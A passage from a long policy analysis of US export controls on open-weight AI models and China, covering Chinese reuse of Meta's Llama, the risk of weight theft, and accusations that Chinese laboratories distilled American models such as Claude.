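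The controls on weights were never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. WilmerHale reported that BIS would not enforce the rule and had promised a replacement. The official announcement said that the rule "stifled American innovation", a complaint that Harvard Law Review mentions alongside the rule's country-by-country caps on chips. The rule had always exempted published weights, so its withdrawal changed nothing for open-weight developers and does not count as a success for the China argument made on their behalf.

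The rule's legal status remained unclear. Harvard Law Review treats it as rescinded. But Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* reported in February 2026 that BIS had only just sent a follow-up rule for White House review, and that BIS's published agenda described rescinding "portions" of the original. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and chips, said in June on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was not enforcing the earlier model controls.

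### Chips and the case against free publication

People who wanted stronger controls criticized the exemption for published weights. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips partly because training a leading model takes so many of them. A Chinese company that downloads finished American weights doesn't have to train the model. It still needs chips to fine-tune and run it, but far fewer than training would have taken. On this view, American taxpayers and companies bear the cost of the chip controls while American developers give away much of what the controls are supposed to protect.

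Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) claims only that open models may help adversaries keep pace in certain areas of AI research. Critics of open release could cite reports that Chinese military researchers had adapted Meta's Llama as an example.

The weakness in the case is that a download only helps a developer who doesn't already have a model as good. Just Security distinguishes between states and smaller groups. China may have powerful closed models of its own, so one more American release adds little to what its government can do, whereas a terrorist group may depend on what it can download. Free publication would then give the most help to people whom chip controls were never meant to stop. Publication also doesn't make those controls useless against China, because a country short of chips can download a model and still be unable to serve it to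 hundreds of millions of users.

### Hawley's ban in both directions

The Chinese company DeepSeek brought the subject back to Congress when it released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban trade in AI models with China in both directions. This would make it very hard to post American weights lawfully, because a public download page is also open to people in China.

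Just Security's article, written soon after Hawley introduced the bill, uses the China argument against export controls on open models generally. It argues that developers would have to check each recipient's identity, which would end open access as people now understand it. It adds that China could get around the controls through theft or intermediaries, as buyers of restricted chips already do, and that Americans could still misuse the models. The article combines the claims about lost users and futility in its conclusion that controls would "erode U.S. leadership in open-source AI without effectively mitigating foreign risks".

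But the article accepts the argument only in part. It warns that treating open-source dominance as a measure of national power could encourage a reckless arms race, and notes that trade, investment and alliances also bring influence. It proposes that developers assess each model under independent oversight, and that only vetted researchers get access to the most dangerous ones. Opponents could object that this would also leave a gap for Chinese developers to fill. The proposal partly answers that objection, because the assessment would consider which capabilities are already available. An American model no more dangerous than a Chinese one already online would therefore have a good case for release.

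The import provisions of Hawley's bill answer the China argument for users in the United States, which the other proposals did not. A startup in Ohio that could no longer get new American weights could not lawfully switch to DeepSeek's. China would gain no American users, though the startup might be left with nothing, as Yann LeCun had feared would happen under SB 1047. A startup in Jakarta could still switch, and the United States would have given up its own open releases without affecting the Chinese ones. Congress has not passed the bill. The China argument was available to its opponents, but there is no sign that the argument stopped it.

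### Where a control can still act

In a September 2026 article for Lawfare, a site on national security law, Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". Trying to control copies already in circulation would be wasted effort. The federal measures so far suggest three earlier points where a control could apply.

The Diffusion Rule warned cloud companies to ask whether a foreign customer renting computing power to train a model above the threshold meant to export it. Limits on chips take effect before training and apply whether or not the developer plans to publish the model, so they are the only American control with much chance of reducing Chinese open releases. Even a recent Just Security article making the China argument accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment impose "meaningful costs and delays", though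 it denies that they can determine who leads in AI.

The government can also control access to hosted models, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. It sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a license. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the license requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. McGuire said Biden officials had generally spared emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the effect on American business.

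The letter's legal basis was weak, partly because it is doubtful that hosted access counts as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the country. The letter also applied to foreigners everywhere, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the letter. Commerce exempted some trusted partners three days later, and Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts.

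One day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and advertised access without borders. Lawfare presents this as the market's response to the order. The release is a vivid example for the China argument, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order did not create the capability. The order may have changed how willing foreign customers were to depend on American services. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that a country able to "turn off the switch" would hurt its own AI companies too.

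Export controls on a model's weights have to be applied before the weights are uploaded. In principle, Commerce could send a letter about an American open-weight model while its weights were still private. The developer could reply that publication is exempt, and a court would then have to decide whether the government can require a license to make something public. Commerce keeps such letters confidential, so nobody outside the department and the company has to know about one. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that China's government is apparently considering export limits on open weights. If it adopted them, it would face the same deadline.

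## Whether American open weights helped Chinese developers catch up

Supporters of export controls on weights argue that free American releases helped Chinese developers catch up. If so, people who oppose limits in order to protect America's technical lead have been defending releases that helped shrink it.

In early 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, told Premier Li Qiang that China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most of its language models were built on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, according to the South China Morning Post. Less than two years later, Chinese developers were publishing most of the best open-weight models in the world. How much Llama contributed to that success depends on how developers built on it, because some ways of building on a model save much more work than others.

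### Four kinds of help

A company that runs downloaded weights unchanged avoids the whole cost of training, but it gets only what Meta gave everyone else and learns little about how to train a model.

A developer can also fine-tune the weights. The fine-tuned model's general abilities still come mostly from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, and a developer that fine-tunes someone else's base model skips that stage.

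A developer can also copy only the architecture, meaning how many layers the model has and what each layer does to the numbers passing through it. The developer then sets the model's weights to random numbers and trains them from scratch. It needs its own data, chips and engineers, and saves only the effort of finding a good design.

Finally, a developer can learn from published papers and free software without using anyone's model at all.

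Developers need a model's weights only to run or fine-tune it. A company that keeps its weights private can still describe its architecture in a paper, and researchers can share methods and tools even if the law restricts weights. So even if American openness in general helped China a great deal, that would support restricting weights only to the extent that Chinese developers used the weights themselves.

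### What 01.AI took from Llama

The best-known dispute over this distinction concerns Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter open-weight model from 01.AI, a startup led by Kai-Fu Lee. On February 21, 2024, the *New York Times* reported that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama, and that the startup had "built on Meta's technology" by training the system with new data. Most readers would have taken this to mean that 01.AI started with Meta's trained model and improved it.

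EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own open models, replied that the *Times* had misread its own evidence, a Hugging Face discussion from November 2023. In that discussion, a user asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi-34B so that software written for Llama 2, which looks up components by name, would work with it. The request showed that the two models had the same structure, but not that 01.AI had started from Meta's weights. According to EleutherAI, 01.AI had trained its own weights.

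EleutherAI also argued that the structure was not Meta's secret. Llama 2 differs in a few ways from the original transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. Google researchers introduced two of the changes, one that slightly improves quality and another that makes serving many users at once more efficient. In 2021, the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology introduced the method Llama 2 uses to track word positions. Several groups, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia, proposed the remaining change, which makes training more reliable. 01.AI could have read about all of these changes in published papers.

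Copying Llama 2 probably still had some value. Meta had shown that this combination of ideas worked in a large model, which matters because a failed training run is expensive. Copying the design also made Yi easier to use with the many programs people had already written for Llama.

Meta said almost nothing about its training text and did not publish its training code, so 01.AI had to do the harder part itself, assembling an English and Chinese dataset and building the systems to process it and train on it. The account of this work comes from 01.AI's technical report, which appeared two weeks after the *Times* article and may have been partly a response to it. The company had a reason to emphasize its own efforts, and EleutherAI had a reason to defend open release. But both sets of weights are public, so anyone who suspected Yi was a modified Llama could have compared them.

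EleutherAI concluded that Yi-34B was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on models with private weights, such as Google's PaLM, whose published ideas spread anyway. If Meta had kept Llama 2's weights private too, 01.AI might have lost some convenience and some confidence in its design, but it would have had to do much the same work.

### ChatBIT

Chinese military researchers did use Meta's weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article published on November 1, 2024, described ChatBIT, a model built on those weights and intended to gather and process intelligence for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Six researchers had presented it in a paper that June. Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the other four at civilian universities.

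Pomfret and Pang identified the underlying model as Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. Llama 2 followed in July. In the abstract of *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) identify the model as LLaMA-13B, a first-generation model with 13 billion parameters. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the model on them to answer military questions. The "open-source intelligence" in their title means intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports, not open-source software.

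Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of the same LLaMA model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These gains are modest, and training on military dialogues would probably bring a model's wording closer to a military reference answer even if its answers were no more accurate.

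Reuters also reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models. The figure seems to come from *Vicuna* (2023), in which LMSYS claimed that its model had more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT. LMSYS used GPT-4 as the judge, not as the standard of comparison, and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna cost about $300 to train, so outperforming it was not a sign of great resources or skill.

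Analysts disagreed about ChatBIT's importance. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) considered it powerful, noting that it correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna failed to answer correctly. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 training records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, used to train most models.

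Pineau's comparison confuses fine-tuning with pretraining. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, and Meta had already done that work. Cheung says the original model was trained on one trillion tokens. The ChatBIT researchers could use just 100,000 records because they got the pretrained model for free, which is what critics of open release object to. But it was a small model from early 2023, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

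### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy forbade military uses, but Meta had few ways to enforce it once the weights were public. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back* quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model "irrelevant". The spokesperson said China was investing more than a trillion dollars to surpass the United States, and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies.

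Meta was right that the model was outdated, since it had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but wrong to suggest that this was a single case. Reuters had also found researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company, using Llama 2 to develop radar-jamming strategies. According to Cheung, this raised the score for successful jamming in their simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. Cheung also describes studies of Llama-based models for police work, and work with Llama 2 at an institute of the state arms manufacturer NORINCO aimed at making simulated forces more realistic for training.

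Meta was also making much larger claims for its models that week. It had just opened Llama to American military contractors, and Fortune (2024) reported on November 5 that Meta executive Nick Clegg predicted a global open-source standard would "form the foundation for AI development around the world". If Llama was important enough to become that foundation, it could hardly be irrelevant to the Chinese developers who built on it.

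Meta's stronger argument was that Chinese developers had their own models. The Foundation for American Innovation agreed in *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), although it favored controls on dangerous models and wrongly treated ChatBIT as already deployed. It did not find the PLA's use of a much weaker Llama especially worrying, because a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivaled the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on most available benchmarks. It was concerned that Meta had committed to publishing ever more capable models, and that one far ahead of anything in China would let Chinese developers reach the state of the art "overnight".

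Patent filings from late 2024 suggest that Chinese military researchers did not depend on Llama. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found that the PLA and Chinese defense companies had very likely used both foreign and domestic models. In October 2024, a research academy within NORINCO applied for a patent on an intelligence model based on ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu and Tsinghua University. In December, one of the military institutes behind ChatBIT filed a patent application that mentioned Llama alongside ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and other models, and listed one of ChatBIT's authors among the inventors. Haver also assessed that by early 2025 the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly.

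### Companies that adapted Llama and companies that trained their own

Civilian companies provide stronger evidence that American weights were useful in China. Triolo and Schaefer (2024), in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, counted about 50 Chinese companies developing models. They wrote that most Chinese firms seeking business uses for generative AI relied on OpenAI's or Google's hosted models, or on open models such as Llama, instead of training a very large model themselves. The firms that used Llama avoided the cost of training such a model, which many could not have afforded.

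Chinese regulators also acted as if foreign models mattered. A draft standard would have required providers of AI tools to use only third-party base models registered with the authorities, which could have effectively banned foreign ones. The standards body dropped this requirement in May 2024. Triolo and Schaefer inferred that regulators were more worried about harming innovation than about the security of foreign models. The regulators' decision is more persuasive evidence than the warning to Premier Li because they gave up some control, whereas the Beijing Academy develops models itself and could expect to benefit if the government decided that China needed more of its own.

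That warning also supports the counterclaim less than it first appears to. Mendoza (2024) reports in *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* that the researchers gave China's reliance on American technology as a reason it was falling behind. A company that adapts Llama gets a usable product quickly but does not practice pretraining, so a country full of such companies might be slower to develop a leading model of its own.

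Some Chinese companies went on to develop leading models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) states that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama "and its architecture" but that the best Chinese models did not depend on American-trained ones for long. As evidence of this early reliance, it links to a project that adapted Llama to Chinese and to an article about 01.AI, so its "many" includes both developers who used Meta's weights and developers who used only its architecture. These two groups took very different amounts from Meta, and the paper does not give the size of either.

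By one count, more than a dozen Chinese organizations were releasing powerful models by late 2025. Alibaba had been developing Qwen since long before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. DeepSeek's own breakthrough models used a "mixture of experts", a design that reduces computation by activating only some parts of the model for each input. Mistral had already used this design in Mixtral, and DeepSeek found a particularly effective version of it. Engineers at these companies may have learned something from earlier work with Llama, but nobody could have made DeepSeek's models by fine-tuning Llama.

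The best American open weights also became less attractive to Chinese developers. On December 4, 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the top American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. That ranking exaggerates the gap because developers can tune their models to please voters. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, only three of the Chinese models listed by Meinhardt and colleagues scored higher than gpt-oss-120b. A small Chinese company might still have found OpenAI's weights useful, but the leading Chinese laboratories had models at least as good.

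### How much time the weights saved

There appears to be no published estimate of how many months American open weights saved Chinese developers. Those who say open release accelerated China cite cases of Chinese developers using American models, while those who deny it cite the models China later produced. Neither kind of evidence is enough to estimate the time saved, because that would require knowing what Chinese developers would have done without Llama.

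Release dates give a rough idea of how long a Chinese company might have had to wait for a domestic replacement for Llama. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and 01.AI had published Yi-34B by that November, nine months later. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable model by early November, less than seven months later. The delay would probably have been shorter for many users, because other Chinese models appeared in between and an American limit would not have stopped Mistral from publishing its weights in France. It could have been longer if Yi and DeepSeek's models would have arrived later without Llama, though EleutherAI's account suggests that Yi would not have been delayed much.

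The ChatBIT project might not have taken any longer without an American model. Its researchers published their paper in June 2024, seven months after a Chinese base model more than twice the size of the one they used became available. Fine-tuning and running that model would have required more computing power, but they could also have used a smaller Chinese model.

These figures measure how soon someone in China could have used a model of a certain quality, not how soon a Chinese laboratory could have matched the best American closed models, which is what people usually mean by catching up. To match them, a laboratory has to do its own pretraining at a very large scale, and Meta's weights do not replace the data, chips and experience which that requires.

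In 2024, Triolo and Schaefer expected that if Meta, Google and Mistral stopped publishing increasingly advanced models, Chinese companies would turn to "more innovative solutions", such as small but capable models that needed fewer chips. Meta kept publishing, so nobody can test this now. If they were right, a limit on American weights would have hurt Chinese companies at first but might have pushed some of them to learn earlier how to train efficient models of their own.

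Chinese laboratories also had help unrelated to open weights. They could distill closed American models and learn from each other. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Two Loops* (2026), attributes faster iteration among Chinese laboratories partly to their habit of publishing model details and to a collaborative ecosystem. Any estimate of Llama's contribution would have to separate it from these causes.

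### Americans building on Chinese models

Developers in the United States have also built on Chinese work. Llama 2 used Zhuiyi Technology's method for tracking the positions of words. In 2024, Stanford University's Llama 3-V model drew on open-source code from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI built off open-source code matches American tech*. American companies have since used Chinese weights too. For example, the coding company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi.

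It is harder to say how common this is. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese base models accounted for 63 percent of the new fine-tuned or derivative models published on Hugging Face in September 2025. But the people who upload such models may live anywhere, and many companies never publish the versions they adapt. The figure shows that developers around the world were choosing Chinese base models, but not how many of those developers were American.

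If Llama helped China, then by the same reasoning Kimi and Qwen now help the United States. An American startup that fine-tunes Kimi saves the cost of pretraining, just as a Chinese startup did when it fine-tuned Llama. Anyone who counts the Chinese savings as a loss for America should also count the American savings as a gain. Few people on either side of the debate have tried to work out the balance.

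The comparison also limits the counterclaim, because the companies that gain most from free weights are rarely the ones that determine which country leads. American startups could download Qwen, but that is not why OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier. Likewise, a Chinese laboratory that was already training its own models in 2024 had much less to gain from Llama than its customers did.

The United States has closed models more capable than the Chinese weights its startups download, so the Chinese releases mainly save Americans money. In 2023, by contrast, Meta's weights may have given some Chinese users abilities that they could not easily get from a domestic model, even a paid one.

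### Which developers gained, and when

The evidence that American open weights sped up Chinese developers is strongest for 2023 and the first half of 2024, and for companies and researchers who adapted models without training their own. They saved the cost of pretraining and probably several months of waiting for a Chinese alternative. Some of them worked for the military or the police, although the published projects were experiments with models well behind the frontier.

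The evidence suggests that American open weights gave only a little help to the Chinese laboratories that later led the field. These laboratories could learn from Llama's architecture and practice on its weights, but most of the ideas in the architecture were already in public papers, and they still had to do the expensive work themselves. Early experiments with Llama may have shortened this work by more than outsiders can see, since companies rarely publish their failures and false starts.

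From 2025 onward, American open weights can have done little to help the leading Chinese laboratories, which had models as good or better. This could change if an American company published weights clearly better than any in China. Chinese laboratories could then fine-tune them and study them closely, and the counterclaim would be much stronger than it was for Llama. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg presented open release as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, and that Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

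## Whether closing American models would keep them from China

The best-known argument that closing American models would not keep them from China comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He made it in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published on July 23, 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that a model small enough to fit on a thumb drive was fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies were far from secure enough to prevent it. Closing the models, he argued, would leave the best ones to a few large companies and the adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses missed out.

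Chinese developers who used Llama could do so because Meta gave it away. If Zuckerberg was right, China would have obtained it anyway.

### What the claim requires

The claim holds only if China can steal the weights of leading models and does so soon enough for the copies to be useful. It must also keep stealing them, because a stolen copy does not improve when the developer trains a better model. Closing the models must also do substantial harm to American and allied users, because even a small chance of keeping the models from China could outweigh a minor harm.

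Zuckerberg was right that a model is small enough to carry. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes at the same precision and still fit on a few drives. Running such a model requires data-center hardware, which a large state has.

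The claim about who would lose is weaker. A startup in Nairobi can pay to use a closed model through its developer's service. It cannot alter the model freely or run it privately, and the US government can order the developer to cut off foreigners, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. These are real losses, but the startup can still use most of the model's capabilities.

Zuckerberg also wrote that American companies should work closely with their government and allies to gain a lasting "first-mover advantage". If a head start is valuable, then delaying a rival is valuable too, even if the rival eventually gets the model.

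### Theft

Two months before the essay, Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how attackers might steal weights and what would stop them. They identified 38 kinds of attack, from bribing employees to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security. Level 3 should stop most criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers. Only level 5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The researchers thought no company could reach level 5 yet, and they expected it to take about five years and require help from national security agencies.

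Developers have not claimed that they can protect their models from a determined state. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 under a standard it called ASL-3, it said the standard did not cover state programs that specifically targeted the company. So Zuckerberg's low opinion of the industry's defenses was reasonable in 2024, and probably still is for attacks by a determined state.

AI companies have had several known security failures. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the original LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. That same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology, but according to the *New York Times* did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024, federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files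 about the company's AI chips and data centers while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. Those files would help someone build the machines that train models, but they did not include a model.

There appears to be no public record of China stealing the weights of a frontier model. A theft could still have happened, since a company might not notice one and a government might keep quiet about it. But if American accusations are true, Chinese laboratories have gone to great trouble to collect the answers of closed American models, including by questioning Claude through thousands of accounts. A laboratory that had Claude's weights would not need to do this. China's intelligence services could have stolen weights without sharing them with commercial laboratories, but such a theft would have done little for the Chinese models that the rest of the world uses.

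A thief also has reasons not to publish a stolen model, because doing so would reveal the theft and give away the advantage. If China stole a closed model, its government might gain all of the model's capabilities, while a criminal in another country would gain none of them.

### How distillation works

A developer can distill a model without stealing its weights. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those answers one token at a time. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind as the teacher would.

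The most useful answers include the teacher's steps, because the student can then learn the procedure as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student's developer can use these grades for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader for this purpose.

Distillation requires a student model that is already capable. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a typical project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, expanded them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model whose pretraining Alibaba had already paid for.

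This project is one of many described in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation. It drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs* reports that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had earlier written about the Chinese military's use of Llama, found more than 60 papers in which scientists linked to the military tried to transfer the reasoning of Western models to smaller ones. These documents are the best public evidence that distillation of American models is common in China, because the people who did it wrote them. However, they mostly describe small models, while the dispute between the two governments is about the largest ones.

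### The accusations

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence of it. Neither published that evidence. In April, the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy American models, as PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reported.

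In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

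Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That behavior looks more like a laboratory gathering training data than ordinary customers using the model. But Anthropic did not publish the records, and it competes with the companies it accused. It also used the accusations to support chip controls, arguing that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

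The White House took up the issue in an April memo, which called the alleged copying "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026). By September, Anthropic's figures had grown enormously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed these exchanges to four laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
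| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |

It is hard to say how much training data these numbers represent. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. The two companies saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but they may have used others only to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research.

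On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies of distilling American models and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek do not fit together. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the other models on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several periods. The mistake is a reason not to treat the list as a careful record of what went into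 R1, though it does not show that DeepSeek is innocent.

### Kimi K3

The most serious accusation concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3, which launched on July 16, 2026, and beat several leading American models on some tests. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. His post, which NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes, gave no details that outsiders could check. The security agencies repeated the charge in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

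Some public evidence suggests that K3 learned from text written by Claude. Users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But text written by Claude is all over the web, so this evidence can't show how Moonshot got it, whether it came from Fable or an older Claude model, or how much it improved K3.

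The timing makes it doubtful that Fable played a large role in K3. Anthropic switched Fable off for all customers from June 12 to July 1, so Moonshot had about two weeks with it after it returned and before K3 launched, plus whatever time it had before the shutdown. That could be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but not for pretraining a model of K3's size. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, but nobody has confirmed this.

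Anthropic's September report also gives the Fable accusation less support than one might expect, given that Anthropic holds the logs. It describes the campaigns it found as aimed at Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, the vast majority of them to Opus. The government may have other intelligence, but on the published evidence it is much more likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers than that Fable accounts for K3's capabilities.

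Moonshot denied the rumors the day before Kratsios posted. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture, not because it was distilled from an existing model (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). He also claimed that a new training method gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion. All of this could be true even if K3 also learned from Claude, since a developer can design a new architecture, pretrain the model on its own data, and then fine-tune it on another model's answers.

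Beijing's denials also leave room for doubt. China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusations baseless, but it also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique and said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026) includes a translation. In July, the Foreign Ministry had attributed China's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Reuters reported that in private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials told the Americans they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

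Like Microsoft and its co-signatories, the Atlantic Council distinguishes distillation itself from unlawful ways of getting a model's answers. Much of the dispute between Washington and Beijing is about those methods. But premise 1 depends only on how much capability the copying transferred, not on whether it was lawful.

### What distillation can transfer

Early research suggested that distillation transferred little of a model's ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mostly picked up its confident style. They improved on tasks well represented in the training examples and hardly at all on others.

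Distillation of reasoning has worked much better. DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The same Qwen model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which the developers of closed models try to hide, so an outsider would probably do less well. Even so, a few hundred thousand good examples can clearly improve a model a lot, and Anthropic's September figures are many times larger.

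Anthropic reports similar results from its own experiments. It found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training examples contained little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. It also concluded that the teacher model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, since a model learns to refuse requests only if its training includes refusals.

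Reuters reported, however, that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a harsh critic of K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance, according to 李. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips, probably to train its models, which it would hardly have needed if copying answers were enough. A model trained only on another model's answers also has trouble surpassing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a September speech, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as reported in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). His claim is too strong, because a laboratory can combine distillation with its own research.

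Nobody has measured how much distillation narrowed the gap between the two countries. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, a conclusion vague enough to fit either view.

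### Leaks compared with publication

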